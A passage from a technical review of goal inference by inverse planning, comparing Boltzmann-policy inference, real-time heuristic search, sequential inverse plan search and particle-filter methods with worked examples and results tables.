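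The formula ignores everything between the first and last positions, but it is close to the one that multiplies action likelihoods. An action's waste is its own cost plus the change in the cost-to-go. When we add up the waste along a path, the intermediate costs-to-go cancel out, provided each action has only one possible outcome. This leaves the length of the path, which is the same for every goal, and the difference in the formula. The shortcut therefore omits only the denominator of the Boltzmann policy, which depends on how good the alternatives were at each step. In the open corridor, the denominators are equal for A and B, so the shortcut gives exactly the earlier posterior of 0.982.

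The denominators matter when the agent has more equally good actions under one goal than under another. Suppose an agent walks two steps east, with one trophy straight ahead and another far to the northeast. For the second trophy, stepping north would have been just as good each time. The Boltzmann policy gives each eastward step a probability of 0.711 under the first goal and 0.440 under the second, so the posterior for the trophy straight ahead is 0.72, whereas the shortcut gives 0.5.

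The table is also valid for only one map. If somebody adds a wall, the planner has to recompute the table, with one run per goal. The table stays small only if the state includes little more than a position. With 20 two-state objects on the grid, a table for 20 goals would need two billion entries.

### Reusing the last search

After one step, an agent faces almost the same planning problem as before, so the observer can start from the previous estimates of the cost-to-go. Real-time heuristic search does this. It begins with heuristic estimates and explores a limited number of states around the agent. It works backwards from the edge of the explored region to update the estimates inside it, and keeps them for the next step. Over time the estimates around the agent's path improve, although no single search has to reach the goal.

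*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* uses this method to infer which word someone is spelling by stacking lettered blocks. Each search has a budget B, such as a maximum number of iterations. With G goals and T observed steps, the computation for exact inference grows at most in proportion to GBT. The budget can also represent a limit on the agent's own planning, which is the idea behind sequential inverse plan search.

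The experiments used a budget of 100 and between 145 and 807 possible words, so one observed action could require about 80,000 search iterations. Exact inference on a laptop took 7.3 seconds per action when it used breadth-first search, which explores the nearest states first, and updated only every second step. It gave the correct word an average posterior of 0.153. Using A* within the budget and updating after every step raised this to 0.186 but took 38 seconds per action. Accuracy generally rose with the budget, so a small B loses information about the goal.

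The computation needed to run the searches is O(GBT), which is linear in every quantity, but searches that stay within their budget can return inaccurate action values. In the blocked corridor, an agent with goal A takes a step to the right, toward the side passage. A full planner gives this step the same probability under A and B, so the posterior stays at 0.5. If the budget runs out before the search reaches the wall, the estimates for A are still the heuristic ones, 5 for a step to the left and 7 for a step to the right, and the step to the right gets a probability of only 0.119 under A. The posterior for B, the wrong goal, then rises to 0.881, and to 0.982 after a second step.

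A slightly larger budget would fix this example. In harder environments, the search may have to examine a huge number of arrangements of doors, keys and other objects before it finds that a route that looks short is blocked. Because planning is PSPACE-complete, no fixed B gives accurate values in every environment, and probably no B that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description does either. If B has to grow exponentially to keep the likelihoods accurate, O(GBT) grows exponentially too. The number of goals G can also become very large, a separate problem that particle filtering addresses.

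Reusing old estimates helps only a little with prediction on a new map. Those estimates are based on the old map's walls, so the search has to start again from the heuristic, and its first predictions are the least reliable.

### Checking plans instead of actions

For robots that move objects, even a short observation contains many actions. The demonstrations in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati and colleagues) last 80 to 120 frames. To compute action likelihoods, the observer would have to plan the rest of the task again at each frame, for every plan under consideration. With ten candidate explanations, five plans for each and 100 frames, that would be 5,000 planning problems per demonstration, not counting the alternatives to each action.

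Zandonati and colleagues instead split the likelihood into two parts. The first is the probability that the demonstrator would choose a particular plan, which is a sequence of operations such as picking up a box and placing it in a corner. They compute it with the Boltzmann rule, using β = 0.05 and a cost equal to the distance traveled plus 80 per operation. A plan is therefore about 55 (e⁴) times less probable than one that covers the same distance with one fewer operation. To limit the computation, they consider at most five feasible plans when scoring an explanation.

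The second part is the probability of the observed movements given the plan, and a yes-or-no check replaces action likelihoods here. A program translates every frame into simple facts, such as which object the robot is holding and which region each object is in. The demonstration fits a plan if these facts satisfy the conditions and effects of the plan's operations in the right order. All movements that fit a plan count as equally probable, and the likelihood of an explanation is proportional to the total probability of the plans that the demonstration fits.

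In one task, the rule is to move the object whose color doesn't match the others to the top-right corner, but a green circle is in the way. The demonstrator moves the circle first. A plan for the correct rule can include this extra move to avoid a collision, so the observer does not have to conclude that moving the circle was part of the goal.

Zandonati and colleagues prove that the check is a limiting case of the Boltzmann policy as β approaches 0. (They call this the zero-temperature limit, but β is an inverse temperature, so the temperature becomes infinite.) In that limit, the agent is equally likely to choose any action that leaves the plan possible, however wasteful. The check therefore assumes that demonstrators consider cost when choosing a plan but not when carrying it out.

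They tested the method on 35 tasks on a simulated two-dimensional tabletop. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed explanations as short programs, and the planner scored them over several rounds. On the 25 easier tasks, with three demonstrations each, the resulting explanations led to success in 58.9% of trials with new objects and layouts, compared with 22.4% for explanations the model produced without planner scores. This is good evidence that scoring explanations with a planner helps. The experiment did not include a version that used action likelihoods, so it is not evidence that the planner check is as good as they are.

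A robot can also succeed in a new scene without having learned the correct rule. For example, a robot that has learned to put objects in the top-right corner will succeed at a task that only requires a top corner. This is partly why the success rate was consistently higher than the share of tasks for which the method found the correct rule.

The check ignores how the demonstrator carries out each operation, such as the direction of a reach, a hesitation, or a detour around an empty part of the table. A detour might show that the demonstrator wants to keep objects away from that area, but every path that leads to the same sequence of facts gets the same score. If Alice's observer had used such a check, with picking up a trophy as the only operation, her four steps would have been consistent with all three trophies and the posterior would have stayed at the prior. This matters less for Zandonati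 and colleagues, who work with completed demonstrations in which the objects have already reached their places. An observer who has to infer the goal before the agent reaches it would lose most of the evidence.

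## Sequential inverse plan search

In sequential inverse plan search (SIPS), introduced in 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assumed that the agent itself stops planning early, whereas most of the methods so far treat early stopping as a source of error in the observer's planner. An agent that looks a few steps ahead, acts and then plans again never computes the best route to the goal, so an observer can imitate it with short searches. The algorithm infers the goal together with the plan that the agent seems to be following.

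### An agent that plans a few steps at a time

The simulated agent has a goal and a plan. The plan may be partial, leading only to a promising intermediate state, in which case the agent will extend it later. If the plan covers the current step and state, the agent takes the planned action without further computation. If the plan has run out or something unexpected has happened, the agent plans again from its current state.

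Each round of planning starts with a search budget η, the maximum number of states that the search may explore. The observer doesn't know how much the agent plans, so the model draws η at random from a negative binomial distribution with parameters r and q. It is as if the planner explored another state with probability q at each step, and stopped after failing to do so r times. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, the settings in most of the experiments, the average budget is rq/(1 − q) = 38 states. The most probable budgets are 18 and 19, and about 3% are above 100.

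The search itself is a noisy version of A*. Where ordinary A* always explores the state with the lowest estimated total cost f, the noisy version picks a state at random, with probability

P(explore s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / γ)

where γ sets the amount of noise. At γ = 0.1, a state whose total is one step higher is about 22,000 times less likely to be picked, so the search behaves almost like ordinary A*. At γ = 0.5 it is only about seven times less likely. When the search reaches the goal or uses up its budget, it returns the path to the last state it explored. With a good heuristic that state is usually on the way to the goal. With a poor one, the agent may walk into a dead end.

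In the 2020 version, the agent carries out its plans without error, so all its mistakes come from planning. An agent with a Boltzmann policy plans perfectly and makes mistakes only when carrying out the plan.

### The steps of the algorithm

Computing the exact goal posterior for this agent would require summing over every budget it might have drawn and every path its searches might have taken. SIPS approximates the sum with a particle filter, an algorithm that updates a limited set of weighted hypotheses, called particles, as observations arrive. Each particle consists of a goal, a plan, and the state the agent would now be in if it had followed that plan.

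1. Draw a goal for each particle from the prior and give all particles the same weight.
2. Move each particle forward one step. If its plan covers the step, take the planned action. Otherwise draw a budget and search for an extension.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given the state that the particle predicts.
4. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1. The posterior of a goal is the total weight of its particles.
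5. If a few particles have most of the weight, resample and rejuvenate before the next step.

The second step accounts for most of the reduction in computation. The observer plans for a particle only when the agent has gone past the end of that particle's plan, which is true of only a few particles at a time.

The third step needs a model of observation errors even if the observer sees perfectly, because without one, a single wrong prediction would reduce a particle's weight to zero. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assumed that observed positions have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.25 squares, and that each true-or-false fact, such as whether block A is on block B, has a 5% chance of appearing as its opposite.

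### Two particles on an open floor

Take Alice's four steps south again, with the silver trophy three steps south of her starting point and the bronze five. Suppose the observer has one particle for each of these trophies, with equal weights.

The silver particle's search reaches the trophy and returns a complete plan of three steps south. The bronze particle draws a budget of only 4, so its search stops after exploring Alice's square and the next three to the south. Its partial plan is also three steps south.

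| Alice's step | Silver particle | Bronze particle | Weights (silver, bronze) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Plans three steps south | Plans three steps south | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1 to 3 | Follows its plan | Follows its plan | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 4 | Has its trophy and stays put | Searches again and continues south | 0.0003, 0.9997 |

At the fourth step, the silver particle's prediction is off by one square, which is four standard deviations. This multiplies its weight relative to the bronze particle's by e^−8, or about 0.0003.

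Ramírez and Geffner's method gave the bronze trophy a posterior of 0.881 for the same four steps. SIPS produces a more concentrated posterior because it models an agent that follows its plans exactly, so a single step that doesn't fit a plan is strong evidence against that plan. The extra certainty is justified only if real agents also follow their plans exactly.

The trace took three planner runs, two at the start and one at the fourth step, whereas NIPE needed up to 48 searches for all three trophies. A realistic filter has more particles. With ten per trophy, it would run 30 searches at the start but few later, because a typical budget is large enough to reach any trophy on an open floor.

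### When no particle predicts the next step

Particle filters tend to degenerate, meaning that after a few observations nearly all the weight is on a few particles and the computation used on the others is wasted. The effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures this. For example, 50 particles with equal weights have an effective sample size of 50, but if ten of them share all the weight equally, it falls to 10.

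SIPS resamples when the effective sample size drops below a set fraction (a quarter in the timed experiments) of the number of particles. It draws new particles from the old ones with probabilities equal to their weights, so copies of high-weight particles replace low-weight ones. But resampling can't add a hypothesis that no particle already contains.

In the blocked corridor, for example, suppose an agent that wants A steps left because it hasn't planned long enough to discover the wall. An observer who uses full plans and a Boltzmann policy learns nothing about the goal from this step, because it is equally improbable under A and B. In the SIPS model, the step is strong evidence for A, because a short-sighted agent might take it to reach A but would hardly ever take it to reach B.

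The observer still needs a particle that predicts the step. Three free squares lie between the agent and the wall, and a search for A explores the agent's own square first and then these three. Only a budget of 2, 3 or 4 therefore produces a plan that leads left, and these budgets have a total probability of 2.6%. With ten particles for A, there is a 77% chance that none has drawn such a budget. All the particles are then wrong about the step, and their weights provide no useful information about the goal.

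Rejuvenation deals with this by changing existing particles. One kind of change replans from a time close to when a particle's path diverged from the observed one. In the corridor, this gives the particles for A more chances to draw a small budget. The other kind proposes a different goal, favoring goals close to the agent's current position, so a goal that has vanished from the set can return. The algorithm accepts or rejects each change using a Metropolis–Hastings rule, as in Markov chain Monte Carlo. The rule compares how well the old and new versions explain the observations and corrects for how likely the algorithm is to propose each one.

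All this takes extra planner runs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found rejuvenation hard to tune and left it out of the experiments where they measured speed.

### Accuracy and computation in four environments

Those experiments covered four environments. In Taxi, a taxi carries a passenger across a small grid. In Doors, Keys and Gems, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems. The gems may be behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker has one of 20 goals, each a set of attacks on up to ten servers.

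One baseline was the value iteration on randomly chosen states described earlier. The other was given the observed paths in advance and updated only the states on them. No real observer could do that, but it indicates how well value iteration would perform if it updated the right states. Some paths came from optimal agents and the rest from the simulated agent described above. The accuracy figures below are for inferences made after observing three quarters of each path.

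| Environment | Method | Average time per step (seconds) | Posterior of the true goal | True goal ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (125 states) | SIPS | 2.55 | 0.62 | 67% |
| | Value iteration | 0.16 | 0.79 | 92% |
| | With advance access | 0.12 | 0.81 | 86% |
| Doors, Keys and Gems (about 10^5) | SIPS | 0.86 | 0.61 | 74% |
| | Value iteration | 154 | 0.33 | 33% |
| | With advance access | 7.0 | 0.42 | 80% |
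| Block Words (about 10^5) | SIPS | 4.15 | 0.90 | 91% |
| | Value iteration | 63.6 | 0.21 | 56% |
| | With advance access | 2.12 | 0.45 | 96% |
| Intrusion Detection (about 10^30) | SIPS | 28.0 | 0.87 | 87% |
| | Value iteration | 1,069 | 0.05 | 5% |
| | With advance access | 6.0 | 0.53 | 100% |

SIPS was faster and more accurate than ordinary value iteration in the three larger environments. In Intrusion Detection, value iteration ran for five hours before the first observation and still gave the true goal a posterior probability of 1 in 20 at the end. SIPS also assigned higher probabilities to the true goal in the larger environments than the baseline with advance access did, but that baseline ranked the true goal first more often and was faster in two of the three.

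In Taxi, ordinary value iteration was 16 times faster than SIPS. SIPS was more accurate until halfway along the paths, but value iteration was more accurate by the end. Taxi has only 125 states, so value iteration can work out every route with less computation than a few dozen searches.

Value iteration does nearly all its computation before the agent moves, which the averages don't show. In Doors, Keys and Gems, the baseline with advance access took 150 seconds to start and 0.12 seconds per step, while SIPS took 3.3 seconds to start and 0.70 seconds per step. At these rates, the baseline would take less total time than SIPS if the agent walked for more than about 250 steps in a maze.

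The times also come from different machines, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote SIPS in Julia but the baselines in Python, so the number of states visited is a fairer measure. In Doors, Keys and Gems, SIPS visited about 2,100 states, compared with 250,000 for ordinary value iteration and 10,000 for the version with advance access. Its advantage over ordinary value iteration is 119-fold in states visited, compared with 179-fold in time. In Intrusion Detection, SIPS visited more states than the baseline with advance access.

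The supplement also compares SIPS with a method much like goal mirroring, which computes a new plan for every goal at every step. This method was usually more accurate than SIPS. On suboptimal paths in Doors, Keys and Gems, for example, it ranked the true goal first in 83% of cases after three quarters of the path, compared with 70% for SIPS. But it took 3.1 seconds per step there, compared with 0.87 for SIPS, and more than five minutes per step in Intrusion Detection. The advantage of SIPS in these tests was therefore its speed, and an observer who has time to compute a full plan for every goal at every step will often get better results by doing so.

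### What the partial plans save

SIPS used ten particles for each possible goal in these runs: 30 in Taxi and in Doors, Keys and Gems; 50 in Block Words; and 200 in Intrusion Detection. It considered as many goals as exact inference does, and each goal needed ten initial searches instead of one. Compared with the earlier formula for exact inference, it saved computation by limiting each planner run to a few dozen states and doing no planning at most steps.

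SIPS took 3.3 seconds to start up in Doors, Keys and Gems and 375 seconds in Intrusion Detection. The larger number of goals explains only part of the increase, because each particle also took longer, about 1.9 seconds instead of 0.1. Short searches avoid exploring all 10^30 states of the environment, but each state they do explore has more facts to update and more possible actions to consider.

### Backtracking and failed plans

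Some mistakes are hard to interpret with the other methods. In one of the mazes, the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. It has one key and could collect two more, but it walks past them and uses its key on the first door, which puts the gem permanently out of reach.

SIPS identified the blue gem as the likely goal when the agent turned toward the door, two steps before the failure, and continued to favor it afterwards. SIPS models an agent whose search heuristic ignores doors, so a short search can easily end in front of one. Value iteration favored the red gem throughout, even with advance access to the path. The method that plans from the current state returned to equal probabilities once the key was gone, because it assumes the agent can still reach its goal.

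Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgments on ten paths through such mazes, six of them suboptimal or failed. There were eight participants according to the main text and five according to the supplement. Every six steps, they judged which gem the agent wanted. The correlation with their average judgments was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for value iteration with advance access. On a path where the agent turns back to fetch a key it had ignored, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. The results suggest that human observers allow for short-sighted planning, but only tentatively, because so few people took part and the paths were chosen to show notable mistakes. The results also don't show how often such mistakes occur.

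The reported times for SIPS come from a different configuration than the one used to interpret failed plans. The times in the table are for ten particles per goal without rejuvenation. For failed plans, SIPS had 30 particles per goal and used rejuvenation, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as necessary for highly suboptimal behavior. Interpreting failed plans should therefore take longer than 0.86 seconds per step.

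### Agents that plan differently

The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. One reviewer called the evaluation circular because SIPS interpreted the imperfect paths by assuming the same simulated agent that had generated them. Others objected that an observer rarely knows which planner an agent uses, especially when the agent is a person. The reviewers also noted that the environments were deterministic and that the method assumed a perfect model of them.

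A reviewer also questioned the agent model, asking what the "failures" in the budget distribution were supposed to represent and suspecting that the noisy A* search could loop forever. The budget rules out an endless search, though it may still be a poor model of how people stop planning early.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues responded with tests in which the agent differed from the one SIPS assumed. These are the shares of paths for which SIPS ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path:

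| Agent that produced the paths | Doors, Keys and Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings as SIPS assumes | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Average budget of 8 states instead of 38 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Different heuristic | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Boltzmann policy | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Optimal | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five people | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The drops to 0.53 and 0.43 have different causes. The drop to 0.53, in Doors, Keys and Gems, was due to assuming the wrong budget. When SIPS assumed the correct, smaller budget, its accuracy rose to 0.73, the same as for agents with the usual budget. The 0.43 in Block Words was for agents that used a crude heuristic, which only counts how many parts of the goal are still missing. Their behavior was too erratic to reveal much about the goal, and SIPS scored 0.37 even when it assumed the right heuristic. But assuming the wrong heuristic can also lower accuracy. When SIPS assumed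 the crude heuristic for agents that used a better one, its accuracy was 0.33, compared with 0.77 in the same set of tests when it assumed the right one.

The results for people are the most relevant to the reviewers' objection, since nobody knows what planner the participants used. Each of the five participants produced 30 paths, and accuracy stayed above 0.7 in both environments. But only SIPS was tested on these paths, so the results show that it can work with human behavior, not whether its agent model is better for this purpose than a Boltzmann policy.

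Several reviewers raised their scores after seeing these results. The meta-review recommended accepting the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues provided that they acknowledged two limitations, that the assumed planner might not match the real one and that the model is difficult to estimate. The objection about deterministic environments still stands, because all the mismatch tests used the same two environments, in which every action has one certain outcome. The modeled agent does replan whenever it reaches a state it had not planned for, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave environments with random outcomes to future work.

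### Slips, confused goals and larger studies

A 2021 extension, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, adds two kinds of error. With a small probability, usually 0.05 for the best-fitting models, the agent takes a random action instead of the planned one. It may also temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, such as the misspelling "paer" instead of "pear".

Because the model allows for random slips, one unexpected step doesn't rule out a plan. An observer can also distinguish slips from bad plans. One wrong step could be either, but several in the same direction suggest a bad plan. Suppose the agent in the blocked corridor takes three steps left, up to the wall. If it wants B, it must have slipped three times in a row, with probability 0.05³, or 0.000125. If it wants A, a single search with a budget of 4 explains all three steps. The probability of drawing that budget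 and then following the plan without a slip is about 0.009, roughly 70 times higher.

The extension also included larger studies, in which 18 people judged an agent's goal in Doors, Keys and Gems and 27 did so in Block Words, with 16 paths in each environment. The model's correlations with their average judgments were 0.87 and 0.86, respectively, the highest of the models compared. When the agent had stacked "paer", people recognized "pear" as the goal, whereas a Boltzmann model preferred "reap", which takes fewer moves to spell from there. However, the Boltzmann model did slightly better on paths in Doors, Keys and Gems that contained only slips. It also did well on short-sighted plans in Block Words, probably because the agents there had to undo only one or two actions.

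These results required far more computation than the 2020 speed tests. The model used 100 particles per goal, and its inferences were averages over ten runs, so interpreting a path with three possible gems required 3,000 particles instead of 30.

### Replacing sampled plans with policies

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses a different agent model. Real-time heuristic search updates a single policy for each goal within a fixed budget, and the agent chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule. The search is deterministic, so particles with the same goal always have the same policy, and one particle per goal is enough.

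With this simplification, inference no longer depends on drawing a suitable budget by chance, but it also ignores uncertainty about how far the agent has planned. In the blocked corridor, an observer with too small a fixed budget treated a step toward the side passage as strong evidence for B. With the random budgets of the 2020 model, 97% of searches for A go far enough to find the wall and turn right. The posterior for A is then 0.49, close to the correct value of 0.5.

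People may not model each other's searches in much detail. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* fitted the new model to human guesses about words and found that larger search budgets improved the fit. But A* fitted slightly worse than breadth-first search, which doesn't use a heuristic. This suggests that observers have a good idea of which actions lead toward a goal but don't necessarily simulate how the other person found them.

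The new form also makes it easier to combine actions with language. The system in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) infers a person's goal and policy from what they do and say. If someone asks for "the red key" and there are several red keys, the system uses the person's actions to work out which key would help.

Newer versions of SIPS are much faster. *Research Statement* (Zhi-Xuan, 2024) reports speeds of 10 to 75 actions per second on a single processor, and 13.3 milliseconds per step in a gem maze. In 2020, each step after the first took 0.70 seconds in Doors, Keys and Gems, about 50 times as long. Part of the speedup probably comes from a compiler for planning problems that Zhi-Xuan wrote in the meantime. The statement also describes SIPS as 100 to 1,000 times faster than inverse reinforcement learning. The average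 times from 2020 support this in only one of the four environments. SIPS was 179 times faster than ordinary value iteration in Doors, Keys and Gems, but 38 times faster in Intrusion Detection, 15 times faster in Block Words, and slower in Taxi.

Zhi-Xuan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, describes SIPS as faster than real time with hundreds of possible goals. Shorter searches alone would not make it this fast if every goal still needed its own policy, so the later versions also had to consider only some of the goals.

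## Particle filtering when there are too many goals to list

An observer that considers only some of the possible goals may leave out the right one. Suppose there are 800 equally likely goals and the observer draws 50 particles from the prior. Each draw misses the true goal with probability 799/800, so all 50 miss it with probability (799/800)^50, or about 94%. More planning can't fix this, because the observer can only weigh the goals it has drawn.

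The observer can do better by drawing goals from a proposal distribution that takes the agent's latest actions into account. If the proposal gives the true goal probability q, then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.2, all 50 draws miss it about once in 70,000 attempts. For a 95% chance of including the true goal, the observer needs about 2,400 draws from the prior but only 14 from this proposal.

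### Correcting for the proposal

A proposal distorts the sample, because the goals it favors turn up more often than they should. Importance weights correct this. Write L(g) for the product of the action likelihoods under goal g, and let f(g) be any quantity the observer wants to average over the posterior, such as 1 for one particular goal and 0 for all others. Exact inference needs the sum of f(g) P(g) L(g) over all goals. Multiplying and dividing each term by the proposal probability Q(g) leaves the sum unchanged:

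Σ f(g) P(g) L(g) = Σ Q(g) × f(g) × [P(g) L(g) / Q(g)]

The right-hand side is an average over goals drawn from Q. The observer can therefore estimate it by drawing goals from the proposal and giving each one the importance weight

w(g) = P(g) L(g) / Q(g)

Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 then gives the estimated posterior.

For example, suppose two equally likely goals explain the actions equally well, but the proposal gives one of them probability 0.4 and the other 0.2. The observer draws the first goal twice as often but gives each draw half the weight, so the two goals have equal total weight on average. The correction doesn't work for a goal with Q(g) = 0, because the observer never draws it.

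### How many particles are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of samples needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the proposal:

D = Σ P(g | actions) × log[P(g | actions) / Q(g)]

D is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the proposal gives less probability to goals that are likely under the posterior. If the posterior puts almost all its probability on one goal, e^D is 1/q, which is 800 for the prior in the opening example and 5 for the better proposal. These are rough thresholds, and with 1/q draws the chance of missing the goal is still about one in three. If the posterior is spread evenly over 10 of the 800 goals, drawing from the prior takes about 80 samples.

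The required number of samples grows exponentially with the number of independent parts of a goal, because their divergences add up. Suppose there are 20 things an agent might or might not want, and its actions eventually reveal all of them. A proposal that is right about each one with probability 0.5 needs about 2^20 samples, or about a million, while one that is right with probability 0.9 needs about eight.

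The e^D rule is accurate when the logarithm of the ratio between posterior and proposal stays close to its average. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for a related problem, estimating the probability of a rare event. For a typical draw from the target distribution, the ratio of target to proposal must be very small compared with the number of samples. Otherwise, much of the answer would come from a few draws that the sample probably lacks.

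Improbable goals also have little effect on D. Suppose the posterior is 0.99 for one goal, which the proposal draws half the time, and 0.01 for another, which it draws once in a million attempts. Then e^D is only about 2. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) uses a stricter measure, the chi-square divergence, which depends on the sum over goals of the squared posterior divided by the proposal. That sum is about 100 here. A few samples would give nearly the right posterior for now, but they would almost certainly miss the second goal, which matters if later actions favor it.

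The observer cannot tell from the weights alone that the correct goal is missing. If 50 particles contain 50 wrong goals that all fit the actions equally badly, the effective sample size is still at its maximum of 50. The observer has to check separately whether any of the goals explains the actions well.

### Losing a goal and getting it back

A goal can also disappear after the observer has drawn it. If a goal has a total weight of v, resampling n particles eliminates it with probability (1 − v)^n. With v = 0.02 and 50 particles, this happens 36% of the time. Suppose the agent's next two actions are each 20 times more probable under the lost goal than under the others. Exact inference would raise the lost goal's probability from 0.02 to 0.89, but in the particle filter it stays at zero. The lost goal also contributes nothing to predictions on a new map, even if it is what the agent wants.

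Resampling is especially likely to deplete the set of candidate goals, because a goal often stays the same throughout. *Statistical modelling of individual animal movement* (2016) explains the problem for particle filters that track animals. An animal's position changes at every step, so the movement model keeps generating new values for it. A fixed quantity gets no new values to replace those lost, so each resampling leaves fewer distinct ones.

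Once no particle represents a goal, the observer can recover it only by proposing it again. *Counter-Hypothetical Particle Filters for Single Object Pose Tracking* (2023) describes a common remedy, which is to draw some particles at each step from outside the current set, for instance from a uniform distribution. With 800 goals and five uniform draws per step, a particular goal would be drawn only about once every 160 steps, so these draws also need a good proposal distribution.

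Bringing back a goal also takes extra planning. Its weight must reflect everything the agent has done, so the planner has to compute the likelihood of each past action under that goal. Filters in other fields have a similar problem. According to *Transdimensional Data Assimilation for dynamic model selection problems* (2026), rejuvenation takes far more computation than reweighting or resampling, so the filter does it only every few steps or when the particles have become too alike.

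*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that helps the person steering it, with several safeguards in case its list of goals is incomplete. A language model proposes goals, such as opening the oven, until the estimated coverage reaches 0.95. The estimate is 1 minus the fraction of draws that produced a goal seen only once. The system also caps each goal's weight at 0.95 and stops helping if the person's movements fit none of the goals.

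The coverage estimate measures how much of the proposal distribution the system has seen, so it can be high even if the language model would never suggest the person's actual goal. In a study, 11 of 12 participants preferred this system to the three alternatives. The alternatives also differed in how they helped, so the study does not isolate the benefit of updating the set of goals.

### Open-ended sequential inverse plan search

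*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* extends SIPS to goals that the observer has not listed in advance. Its test is a version of Block Words in which the agent may be spelling any English word of three to eight letters that the available blocks allow. After each action, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Draw N new words from the proposal, based on the latest action and the current towers of blocks.
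2. For each new word, run the planner along the agent's whole path so far and compute the likelihood of every action.
3. Give each new word its importance weight, the prior times the likelihoods divided by the proposal probability.
4. For words already in the set, update the policy and multiply the weight by the likelihood of the latest action.
5. Resample the old and new words together down to N particles, and merge copies of the same word by adding their weights.

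The planner handles at most 2N words per step, which is four when N = 2, compared with as many as 807 for exact inference. Because step 2 goes back over the whole path, the total computation could grow with the square of the number of actions. In practice it grows almost linearly, because the algorithm can reuse likelihoods it has already computed.

The proposal uses a letter-sequence model, which estimates from word frequencies how likely letters are to occur next to each other. The agent has to stack a word from its last letter upward, so a tower that reads "ink" could be the end of a longer word, and the model can complete it. Usually the proposal completes the tower that the agent has just added to. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the agent may have moved the block to reach one underneath, so the proposal tries to build a word with a block from underneath. If that also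 fails, it picks another tower, favoring the more word-like ones.

Suppose the agent puts *i* on top of *n* and *k*. The proposal produces "pink", which fits the actions so far. Then the agent puts *t* on top of *p*. The tower still reads "ink", so the letter-sequence model would produce "pink" again, but an agent that wanted to spell "pink" would have little reason to cover the *p*.

The planner calculates how much longer each action makes the route to "pink". Suppose *t* was on the table, and picking up a block and placing it are separate actions. Picking up *t* makes the route two actions longer than necessary, and placing it on *p* adds another two, because the agent will have to remove it again. With β = 1, the value in the experiment, each of these actions is less probable than the best one available by a factor of e². Together they reduce the likelihood of "pink" by a factor of about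 55 compared with taking the best action both times, so resampling will probably remove that goal.

### A difficulty with the weights

The importance weight requires Q(g), the total probability of proposing the word g from any tower. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* instead uses the probability of the word given the one tower sampled for the proposal. The justification is that the reciprocal of this probability averages to 1/Q(g), which is enough for a particle filter.

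This is strictly true only if every tower the proposal might choose could lead to the word. Suppose the proposal chooses the tower "ink" half the time and "at", which can't become "pink", the other half. After choosing "ink", it completes it to "pink" with probability 0.4. The total probability of proposing "pink" is 0.2, but the algorithm divides by 0.4, so "pink" gets half the weight it should. Adding particles would not remove this error. The measured results below are still valid because they already include the error's effects, but the weights can't be assumed to be exact.

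### Comparing the inferences with people's guesses

The experiment used 16 scenarios. In some, the agent built a word more or less in order. Some made a tempting guess irrational, as in the "pink" example, and others began with misleading actions or had an uncommon word as the goal. Each of 100 participants watched eight scenarios and typed in as many guesses as they liked, adding and removing words as the agent acted. The analysis left out 175 of the 800 responses because the participants had never updated their guesses or had only added to them.

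The measure of similarity was intersection over union. The people and the model each give every word a probability. The score is the sum of the smaller probability for each word, divided by the sum of the larger. Two distributions that share half their probability score 0.33.

Open-ended SIPS scored between 0.33 and 0.36 with 2 to 50 particles, and scored highest with 2. Exact inference scored 0.31, and the proposals alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. Comparing two random halves of the participants with each other gave a score of 0.44.

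The differences between the models are small and depend on the proposal. With a simpler proposal that completes a randomly chosen tower, open-ended SIPS scored only 0.29 to 0.32, about the same as exact inference. The researchers also chose the proposal and other settings to increase the overlap with these same participants' guesses, which gives open-ended SIPS some advantage. The case for planning is clearer in the scenarios with irrational alternatives, where both people and open-ended SIPS were considerably more accurate than the proposals alone. In one of these, the agent put *m* on top of *f*, which made "make" and "fake" less likely than "take", and only the model without planning failed to infer this.

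### Accuracy and running time

A less accurate model can match people's guesses better if it makes the same mistakes they do. In one scenario, the agent was spelling "chump" and the actions made "jump" and "hump" look likely. Most participants didn't think of "chump" until the last step, and open-ended SIPS with two particles didn't generate it until then either. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability two steps earlier, which was more accurate but less like the human guesses.

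A word like this is hard to find by sampling. If the proposal gave it a probability of 0.02 at every step, two draws per step over 12 steps would still miss it 62% of the time.

The appendix reports accuracy as the average posterior of the true word, along with how much this varied between runs:

| Method | Particles | Seconds per action | Posterior of the true word | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
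| Exact inference, breadth-first search | – | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Exact inference, A* | – | 37.95 | 0.186 | 0 |
| Open-ended SIPS, breadth-first search | 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| | 20 | 0.44 | 0.173 | 0.069 |
| | 50 | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Open-ended SIPS, A* | 2 | 0.32 | 0.186 | 0.225 |
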